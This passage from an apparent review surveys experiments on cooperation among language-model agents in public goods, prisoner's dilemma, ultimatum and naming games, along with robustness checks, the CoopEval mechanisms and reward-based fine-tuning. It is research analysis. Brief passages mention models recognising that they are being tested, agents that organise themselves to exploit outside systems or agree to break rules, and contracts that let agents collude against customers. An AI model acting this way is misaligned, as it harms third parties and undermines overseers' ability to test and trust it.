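Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for groups of seven copies of a model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, agents could also spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. Agents' labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

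| Model | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
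| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Only the last five of the nine models are reasoning models. In the human experiment, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

High contributions did not always leave the agents better off. Each agent would have earned 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Judging from the payoffs, o3-mini agents at high effort each lost about 10 tokens per round to punishment, so they earned less than if nobody had contributed. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned more than Llama, although it contributed 5 tokens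 less.

Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested punishment in a diner's dilemma, the bill-splitting game described earlier. Eight agents running on Llama 3.3 70B dined in two groups of four for ten rounds. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

- Cooperate and punish defectors.
- Cooperate and also punish anyone who fails to punish.
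- Cooperate and never punish.
- Defect until punished, then cooperate.

The prompts in four simulations specified that punishing took 1 point from the punisher and either 3 or 6 from the target. Strategies that punish took over the population in all four. The prompts in two other simulations left out the amounts, and the initial defectors took over only in the one that began with more of them.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model would choose to punish, because the agents were following instructions. A formula, rather than the model, also determined when an agent copied another agent's strategy. Once nobody defects, the two punishing strategies earn the same, so chance determines which of them wins. The study shows that the model could follow all four strategies accurately, which makes it suitable for acting as a fixed-strategy opponent in other experiments.

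### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. Li and Shirado (2025) reached a similar conclusion with single-round games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their public goods game, four players each had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the game doubled the contributed points and shared them equally among the players. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

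| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together in groups of four, using every possible mix of the two models. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o at first contributed about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent, and the overall rate settled below 50 per cent. Within a mixed group o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total. Both models adjusted to their partners, much as conditional cooperators do.

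The first two rows show very large differences, but each compares two separately released models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms, which outsiders cannot check. Other differences in training could therefore explain some of the gap. The Claude comparison avoids this problem because only the thinking setting changes, and it shows a small difference.

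Changing the amount of reasoning within a single model has produced mixed results. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps before answering, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. This is good evidence for their claim, although in at least one trial, one of the steps the model listed was to ensure self-interest. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased, although the 12.6 figure comes from one run. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning lowered overfishing from 58 to 35 per cent, but average inequality across all runs, including failed ones, roughly doubled.

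Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked every model to explain its choices. GPT-4o and Llama wrote out reasons before deciding and still contributed, so doing this is not enough to cause free-riding. The content of the reasons may matter more, since agents whose cooperation declined over time mentioned Nash equilibrium or similar ideas much more often than those that became more cooperative.

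Models without reasoning can be just as selfish as reasoning models. In Li and Shirado's study, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that agents defected constantly in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. However, the agents were told to pursue selfish goals, so they may have defected because they were following instructions.

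Wording can change a model's behaviour as much as reasoning does. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, but in none of its 50 replies in Pal and colleagues' single-round control. Li and Shirado asked it whether to give points to a partner, while Pal and colleagues asked it to choose between two letters. The payoffs also differed slightly.

Some models may appear selfish because they consider only the present round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that the reasoning models tended to favour immediate points. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal. The reminder would not have changed a selfish model's aims, so this result suggests that these models had overlooked how their moves affected later rounds.

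Reasoning may also help a model recognise a familiar game and recall the textbook answer that rational players free-ride. An experimenter can test for this by raising the return from 0.4 to 1.2 points for each point contributed. A selfish player should then give everything, because it gets back 1.2 points for each point it gives. A model that still gives nothing is repeating the textbook answer in a game where it no longer applies.

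The evidence so far shows only that several reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 gave much less than comparable models without reasoning when the prompt set no goal. The titles of the two 2025 papers suggest a broader claim. All the models in these studies came out before mid-2026, so newer models need separate tests.

A better test would run one model with reasoning on and off, with no stated aim, with the aim of maximizing its own total points, and with the aim of maximizing the group's total. If reasoning makes the model selfish, contributions should fall even when its aim is the group's total. If reasoning only makes the model better at pursuing its aim, contributions should rise when the aim is the group's total and fall when the aim is its own total in a single-round game. The experimenter should also ask, in separate prompts, how much the model would give if the others gave 0,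 5, 10, 15 or 20 points on average. The answers would distinguish a model that always gives nothing from one that matches the others. Both give nothing in a group of free-riders, but only the second would help a cooperative group last.

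## Checking that the result is not an artefact

A result is an artefact if it comes from the set-up of the experiment rather than from what the experimenter meant to study. For example, two studies of the same dilemma can reach opposite results when they word it differently, as happened in the single-round tests of GPT-4o. Researchers usually check for artefacts by repeating the experiment and changing one feature at a time.

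*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with a test system called SILICA. In August 2026, twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, completed 9,115 runs in five environments, each with reference values from experiments with people.

| Environment | Human reference value | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
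| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Cooperation in 20 to 50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods game, four players, ten rounds | Contributions of 50% in round 1 and 15% in round 10 | 8 of 11 in round 1, 0 of 11 in round 10 |
| Bargaining over money | Average offer of 40% in the ultimatum game, explained below | 1 of 12 |
| Asking for 11 to 20 points, with a bonus for asking one less than the other player | Most common request is 17 | No pass mark; Qwen3-32B came closest |
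| 24 agents trying to agree on one of ten names | Groups always agree | 10 of 12 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds and the other two in at most 7 per cent. A model outside the human range isn't necessarily unlike people, because the range pools many different experiments. People in the experiment that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* used for comparison also fell outside the range, cooperating in 56 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner.

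How behaviour changes is more informative. People contribute less to a public good as the rounds go on. Of eleven models, one did the same, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three did not change. Contributions by a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent, much as people's do. The option to punish raises people's contributions, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible.

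Another test is whether changing partners every round shifts cooperation in the same direction in models as in people. In the experiment with fixed and shuffled partners, it cut people's cooperation from 56 to 28.5 per cent. Under similar conditions, small Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models stayed above 87 per cent, and small Llama and Phi models cooperated more than they had with a fixed partner. A study that reported only average cooperation with a fixed partner would not reveal these differences. According to the review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, simulation studies often judge their results by whether they look plausible.

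### Swap the order and names of the actions

Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, without changing any words or payoffs. Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation fell by 40 percentage points and Qwen3-14B's by 58. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate therefore dropped from 85 per cent of rounds to about 27 per cent, which is within the human range. An experimenter who had used only the second order would have concluded that this model cooperates about as much as people do.

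The names of the actions need a separate test. If the actions are L and R, there are four versions of the prompt, and the table shows how often two models with simple habits would cooperate in each.

| Action listed first | Name of the cooperative action | Model that always picks the first action | Model that always picks L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | L | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperate | R | 100% | 0% |
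| Defect | L | 0% | 100% |
| Defect | R | 0% | 0% |

Both models look like perfect cooperators in the first version, which Pal and colleagues used. Across all four versions, both cooperate half the time on average, which looks like moderate cooperation but is no less misleading. The experimenter should therefore report each version separately.

### Change the layout, then the content

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran ten-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph.

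GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The model must therefore have almost always defected with the table and cooperated with the paragraph.

The same layout changes produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Passing this check with one model is therefore weak evidence that a result will hold in another. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

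SILICA separates changes in presentation from changes in content. Presentation includes the order of the actions, the layout of the persona and whether agents have names or letters. Content includes a selfish or generous persona, moral language, group size and an instruction to reason step by step. Changes in presentation altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes in content did so in 56 of 111.

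Changing how the game is presented gives the model no new information about it, so any effect counts as a failure. The effects of changing the content are harder to judge. A selfish persona removed all cooperation in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, but a model that follows instructions should respond to such a persona. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, even though that request seems more neutral than a persona. An experimenter who adds it only to get tidier answers may determine the result without intending to.

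### Retell the game with another story

The next check is to keep the payoffs the same and change the story, for example to two farms sharing a well or two laboratories sharing data. If cooperation depends on the story, the study has measured a response to that story and not a general tendency to cooperate.

The stories have to match in more than their payoffs. Two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more as a result. A model that cooperates in the story about the well but undercuts the other shop may be taking the customers into account, which is reasonable. Moral language causes a similar problem. Ye and colleagues found that it raised cooperation, but words such as "fair" also give the model information about how others will judge each action.

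Testing a single neutral wording of a prompt is not enough to rule out an artefact. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of how models divide money with a passive partner, recommends running several neutral variations, because slight changes in wording can alter the result. The spread across the variations is part of the finding. If cooperation ranges from 30 to 80 per cent over ten neutral wordings, reporting only an average of 55 per cent with a narrow margin of error would be misleading.

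### Reverse the payoffs

Making contributions profitable in the public goods game reveals whether a model is repeating the textbook answer. A similar test in the prisoner's dilemma is to raise R from 3 to 6 and S from 0 to 2, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

Bin Tareaf tested a version of the game in which cooperation was the dominant strategy. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. Defecting at the end is the textbook pattern for a repeated dilemma, but in this version it only loses points. Three of the ten models with enough data showed some last-round defection of this kind.

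A model that always cooperates passes this check even if it ignores the payoffs, so the ordinary version has to be run as well. Intermediate versions also help. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group risks losing its money if it contributes too little. It varies the size of the risk, includes actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the others do, and compares each agent's choice with the best response to fixed partners. An agent that contributes the same amount at every level of risk may help its group succeed, but the incentive does not explain its contributions.

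### A fixed schedule of offers

Bin Tareaf's most revealing test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who only wants points should accept any positive offer. But people often reject offers below about a third of the total.

In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. A model that imitates people would still reject only offers below about 33, so only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can show whether a model is imitating people or calculating which choice earns more. But each model played both roles, and seven of the nine never made themselves an offer in that range, so the original experiment could not have shown which of the two those seven were doing.

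Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points) and presented each offer twenty times in both versions of the game. The table shows the highest offer that each model would reject under this schedule.

| Change when rejection began to pay 40 points | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Moved to the right place | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
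| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, near the human value | 1 |
| No consistent dividing line | 3 |

Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model in the study, played the altered game correctly. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of imitation. It had no cutoff for accepting offers in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than the 40 it would have received by rejecting them. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points, when rejecting them would have given it 40.

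An average would have hidden these differences. A model that rejected every offer in the altered game would be right on six of the nine offers, or 67 per cent. The median model in the study was right on 61 per cent, so a model could have scored above the median while ignoring the offers.

In experiments on cooperation, a fixed schedule of partners' moves that includes some defections would likewise make every model face the same decisions.

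### A control that overturned an explanation

One of Bin Tareaf's own conclusions failed a later check. In the naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names. A convention counted as established once both agents had proposed the same name in at least 95 per cent of the last 50 meetings. Six models met this criterion after 50 meetings, the earliest possible point. In the five with sufficiently detailed surviving records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings.

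Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer they already shared rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the software replaced any reply it could not parse with the first name on the list.

The control gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still settled on the same name, so they seem to have favoured the name itself, but they now needed 75 to 129 meetings. The rule can't register a convention before meeting 50, so the agents probably spent about 25 to 79 meetings disagreeing, whereas before they had not disagreed at all. The agents could negotiate a name, but they had not needed to when they shared an order.

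Any study should include a check on unreadable replies. If the software counts them as cooperation, a model that often refuses to answer will look generous. Asking again until the model gives a valid letter, as *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* did, can also distort the result. If a model would cooperate half the time, but half of its defections come with an explanation that the software can't read, discarding those replies and asking again raises its measured cooperation to 67 per cent.

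Bin Tareaf found the problem by reading transcripts, after the planned tests had missed it. The study has a single author, and no independent analyst checked the work. The models tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the one reasoning model completed only part of the tests, so the results do not show how the leading models of 2026 behave. Bin Tareaf rates agreement on names as the only robust finding and treats the rest as exploratory.

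### Ask whether the model recognises the experiment

Models learn from text that includes decades of writing about these games, so they may recognise an experiment. To check, an experimenter can ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the prompt seems designed to test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, applied this check to published simulations. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the purpose from the instructions in 65.2 per cent of cases overall and about 84 per cent of those involving strategic games and social dilemmas. Earlier models such as GPT-4o did so in 50.8 per cent of cases on a smaller set of papers, so recognition is probably becoming more common, although the two sets differ.

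A model that recognises a game does not necessarily play it differently. Bin Tareaf also asked models, outside the match, to name each game, and their answers did not predict any of the behaviour that SILICA measured. The comparison covered only twelve small models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

There is some evidence that hiding the theory being tested also changes results outside social dilemmas. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports an experiment on friendships in groups of three, in which a well-known theory predicts patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". After a redesign that made the theory harder to spot, the share of groups that fitted it fell from 61 to 34 per cent. The redesign also made the agents infer from conversation who liked whom, but this change made almost no difference on its own in a further test. The paper reports a drop of 26 percentage points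 from hiding the theory and 14 from giving the agents varied backgrounds.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) directly altered how strongly three open reasoning models treated a situation as a test, then measured their behaviour on safety tasks. The effects differed between models. None of these experiments measured how changing a model's awareness of being tested affects its cooperation, so the size and even the direction of that effect are unknown.

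Such an experiment has to separate the effect of recognising the game from the effect of believing that nothing is at stake. A model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma without thinking that it is in a test, because real price wars have the same structure. To test the first effect, the experimenter could name the game in half the prompts. To test the second, the experimenter could convert the points into real donations in half the matches and tell the model so.

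### Repeat with enough independent runs

Moves within a match depend on one another, so they should not be counted as independent observations. In SILICA, R1-Distill cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds over 11 matches, with a standard deviation of 30 points between matches. Treating each match as one observation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 93 per cent. The interval would be far too narrow, at 67 to 79 per cent, if all 220 moves were treated as independent.

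Ye and colleagues ran 30 matches per condition and counted each match once. By contrast, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* appears to use one 100-round trial per model in each condition. Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent when its partners changed, but a single early defection could have influenced the rest of either trial.

Running many checks makes false positives more likely. SILICA makes 182 comparisons across its changes of presentation and content. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine would appear significant by chance even if no change had any effect. Bin Tareaf corrected for this, so the counts of 8 and 56 are conservative. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, and most of the altered conditions had only ten runs, so some of the other 63 changes of presentation may also have an effect.

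### Do not treat written reasons as proof of motive

A model's explanation of a move may not reflect what caused it, and the same is true of the private plans in the study of promises. Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to think that the models in their tournaments reasoned and did not just recall old matches: the opponents were new, the models had different styles, and their explanations matched what opponents were doing. The last reason is the weakest, because a model could choose by habit and still describe its opponent accurately.

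Changing the conditions gives better evidence of what drives a model's moves than reading its explanations does. If swapping the order of the actions changes the moves, but the explanations mention only trust and retaliation in both versions, the explanations have left out a cause. The experimenter can also edit the reasoning before the model chooses, for example by replacing "my partner will retaliate" with "my partner will forgive". If the move stays the same in nearly every trial, that belief probably did not drive it. Bin Tareaf recorded the models' reasons but did not score them, and classified the models' behaviour by their choices alone.

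### From games to real work

A result can pass all these checks and still apply only to games. None of the studies of language models described here compares a model's behaviour in games with its behaviour when it does a job for someone.

Among people, choices in one game help predict choices in another. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a language model profiles such as "Trust: 2 out of 5" and found the profile that best matched each person's choices. They then used that profile to predict the person's play in a game left out of the matching. For most people, the predictions compared well with those of machine-learning models trained on the omitted game. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish a person's motives.

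Researchers could run the same test on language models, but they would need a varied set of games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* points out that a few versions of the prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish a general disposition from a quirk. That study used 38 games, but its variety is still limited to games whose rules and payoffs are set out in the prompt.

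An agent doing real work has to recognise for itself that it is in a dilemma. Its user has given it a goal, its actions affect third parties, and a mistake may limit what it can do later. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that numbers in a prompt are real stakes only if they persist and restrict the agent's later choices. For example, a reserve that can run out gives an agent something to lose, unlike points that it only collects.

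A direct test would give a dozen models both a game and a task with the same incentives. For example, two coding agents might share a computing budget. Each would finish sooner by taking more than its share, but if both did so, both would miss their deadlines. The researcher would check whether the models that cooperate most in the game also take the least from the budget. With twelve models, a correlation below about 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

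Researchers should also record who gains and who loses, because cooperation between agents can harm others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes a cybersecurity experiment in which agents with separate tasks organised themselves into a group and exploited outside systems. Two agents could also agree to break a rule that each would have kept alone. A study that measured only how well the agents worked together would count both cases as successful cooperation, so a test of workplace agents needs some tasks in which the right choice is to refuse a partner.

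## Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

A designer who wants language-model agents to cooperate can change the rules under which they interact, the instructions in their prompts, or the models themselves. The choice depends partly on what the designer controls. The operator of an online marketplace can set rules for every agent that trades there, but a company that sends an agent into the marketplace controls only that agent's prompt and model. The company also has to prepare for greedy partners, which can easily exploit an agent that cooperates with everyone.

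### Four changes to the rules

*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Each mechanism keeps all the players' original options and adds no points from outside the game. The examples below use the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where defecting in a single round always earns 1 point more than cooperating.

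Repetition keeps the same players together. In the benchmark, δ is 0.8, so after any round a player can expect four more. Against GRIM, a player who defects gains 1 point now and can expect to lose 4 later.

In a reputation system, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. Suppose everyone defects on any player who, in the last three rounds, defected on someone with a good record. The defector gains 1 point, but to restore its record it must then cooperate for three rounds while its partners defect, earning 0 instead of 2 each time. The chances that these rounds take place are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so the expected loss is about 3.9 points. If it keeps defecting instead, it loses 1 point in every later round, for an average total of 4.

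A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows your points.

| | The other delegates | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| You delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| You cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

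Delegating never earns less than either of the other two choices, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. This depends on the mediator cooperating only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated when only one did, the other player could defect and earn 3 points.

A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation therefore dominates, as it would with any payment above 1 point.

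Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Players can earn the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium with a mediator or a contract, and also with repetition or reputation if δ is high enough. For reputation, the record must include partners' own past partners, so that players can tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one. With a simpler record, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but the threat of punishment may not be credible.

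Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms because players can refuse to sign a contract or delegate to a mediator. The theorem therefore does not predict which mechanism will work best with actual models.

### What the six models did

The benchmark's players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game in every combination of models. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In the repetition and reputation conditions, players saw the last three rounds of history. In the mediator and contract conditions, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied.

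The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column gives the average after simulated selection among the models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | |
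| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about a fifth of cases.

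Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. Without that game, contracts would average 0.78 and mediators 0.77. A contract can charge a free-rider directly, without hurting the cooperators.

The trust game scores need a different interpretation from the others because the average payoff measures only how often investors invest. An investment raises the two players' total from 8 points to 20, whether or not the trustee shares the returns. If the investor always invested, a pair would score 1 even if the trustee kept everything in every round. Repetition's score of 0.89 is therefore evidence of trust but not of trustworthiness.

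Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so results for particular pairings are unreliable. The averages pool many more matches, but they depend on the choice of games. Across the four games, the standard error is 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediators and 0.04 for contracts, so the order of these three could change with other games.

Agents can also earn very different amounts even when the average is high. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Both figures are very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

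### Why selection helped

Tewolde and colleagues then used the payoffs from these matches to simulate 1,000 steps of selection with replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models. They left out reputation because players change partners under that mechanism, so it does not produce a separate payoff for each pair of models.

Without a mechanism, a model that sometimes cooperates earns less than one that always defects. Selection therefore removes the more cooperative models, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

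A well-designed mediator reverses this. A model that delegates earns at least as much as a defector against any partner, and more against other delegators. As delegators spread, they meet each other more often and earn still more. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes identified one action as best but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Selection reduces such a model's influence on the average, which is also why mediators caught up with contracts.

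Repetition favours cooperation only if enough players reciprocate. With the benchmark's payoffs and δ = 0.8, GRIM earns an average of 10 points against itself and 4 against a constant defector, while a constant defector earns an average of 7 against GRIM and 5 against itself. GRIM therefore spreads if more than a quarter of the population uses it at the start. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even with repetition. Selection still raised average cooperation in both games to nearly the maximum, so the population probably contained enough reciprocators to exceed the equivalent threshold.

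The scores near 1 describe only the population that remains after selection. A marketplace whose users keep running weaker models would get results closer to the original averages. The simulation also reused payoffs from existing matches, so no model could learn a new strategy and no newcomer could enter with one designed to exploit the others.

### Why longer records did not help

Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and it did worse when players saw more of the chain of past partners, even though the extra information should help in theory. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly, and note that people also tend to judge reputations by simpler rules.

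A suspicious player is also more likely to find a defection in a longer record. Suppose 20 per cent of recorded moves are defections and a model cooperates only if it sees none. The chance that a record contains no defections is 51 per cent for three moves and 13 per cent for nine.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Except for the two versions of Gemini, the models defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so bad records appeared immediately. The models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, so they did not reward good records.

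The evidence that extra information did harm is weaker than it appears from the averages. About two thirds of the gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of δ and history length, and the fuller record did worse in three and better in two. It is safer to conclude that the models failed to benefit from the extra information.

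Another surprising result may come from the scoring. When players saw only the partner's own record in the prisoner's dilemma, the score was 0.54 at δ = 0.7 but 0.32 at δ = 0.9, although a longer expected future should encourage cooperation. The score weights each round by the chance that the match reaches it, so the first round counts for about 30 per cent of the score at δ = 0.7 and little more than 10 per cent at δ = 0.9. If models cooperate at first and then cooperate less, the same moves produce a higher score at the lower δ. Reporting cooperation round by round would show whether the models behaved differently at the two values of δ.

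### What mediators and contracts require

Repetition requires only that players recognise their partners and remember what they did. Mediators and contracts depend on much more.

Players must trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and the mediator needs the authority to act for them. This is easy to arrange if one company runs two coding agents on a shared computing budget, because a scheduler can divide the budget whenever both agents delegate to it. Two rival companies would first have to agree on who runs the scheduler and what it may see.

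A contract works only if someone can check what each player did and collect the payments. It would be easy to charge an agent for every extra hour of computing time, but hard to charge it for careless work that nobody notices. The payments must also be worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer. All parties have to sign, and a player may refuse if it expects to profit by defecting.

Someone also has to design the mediator or contract well. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, mutual delegation was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators the models proposed. Their contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's contracts did so, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. Because the players voted on the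 proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

A mechanism that helps players cooperate can also help them collude. Two sellers could sign a contract that fines whichever one cuts its price first, and their customers would pay more. The marketplace operator therefore has to decide which contracts to allow.

### Instructions in the prompt

Changing a prompt takes far less work than building a payment system. Tewolde and colleagues mention two earlier approaches. Phelps and Russell (2025) gave models prosocial personas, and Nguyen and colleagues (2025) appealed to long-term consequences. Such instructions can work. In the results described earlier, "Be a saint" made four of five models cooperate unconditionally, and a reminder about the total over all rounds made several small reasoning models more reciprocal.

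An instruction that works in one game may fail in another. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, prompted a model to follow strategies like tit-for-tat. The model did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in two bargaining games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, described GPT-4o in its prompt as either purely self-interested or partly moral. This changed its average behaviour, but they considered it insufficient and turned to training.

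Instructions also depend on the person who writes the prompt. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to cooperate unconditionally makes the agent lose 1 point a round and gives its partner 2. A user who cares only about their own points would delete it. That user has more reason to keep an instruction to reciprocate, because reciprocity can earn more than defection if the match is long enough and the partner responds. Appeals to long-term interest have the same advantage, but they don't help in a single encounter because there are no later rounds.

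### Training with a moral reward

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's internal settings, so a user cannot remove its effects by deleting a sentence from a prompt. Its effect on cooperation depends on what the training rewards. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to maximise their own payoffs. The models learned to play greedily in all three of the study's games, even when they had been more cooperative before training.

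In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the reward used to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model played against either tit-for-tat or another learning model. One moral reward was the two players' total points. Another penalized the model by ξ for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. They also combined this penalty with the model's own points.

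The definitions of these rewards show how well each should protect the model from exploitation. Each cell in the table gives the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting.

| Reward | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Total points | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Penalty only | 0, −ξ | 0, 0 |
| Own points and penalty | 3, 4 − ξ | 0, 1 |

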